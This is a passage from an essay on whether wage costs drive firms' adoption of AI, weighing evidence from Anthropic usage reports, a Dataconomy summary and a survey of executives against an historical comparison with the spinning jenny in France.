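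Evidence on employers is thinner. Dataconomy, summarizing another of Anthropic's reports, writes that businesses respond only weakly to price and care more about what a model can do. This is weak evidence against Allen, because a firm that saves hundreds of pounds in wages has little reason to worry whether the AI costs £5 or £10. The data also cover only businesses that had already decided to buy, which leaves out those that found AI too expensive.

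Anthropic reports that people also use Claude disproportionately for higher-skill tasks, which tend to be better paid. That fits the prediction that firms automate expensive work first. But people may choose Claude for these tasks because it is better at them. Its success rate also falls as the tasks get longer.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. The survey does not show why the effect has been so small. AI may have been unprofitable at the wages these firms paid, or the firms may have lacked people who could make it work. Historians have the same difficulty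 explaining why so few French spinners bought a jenny.
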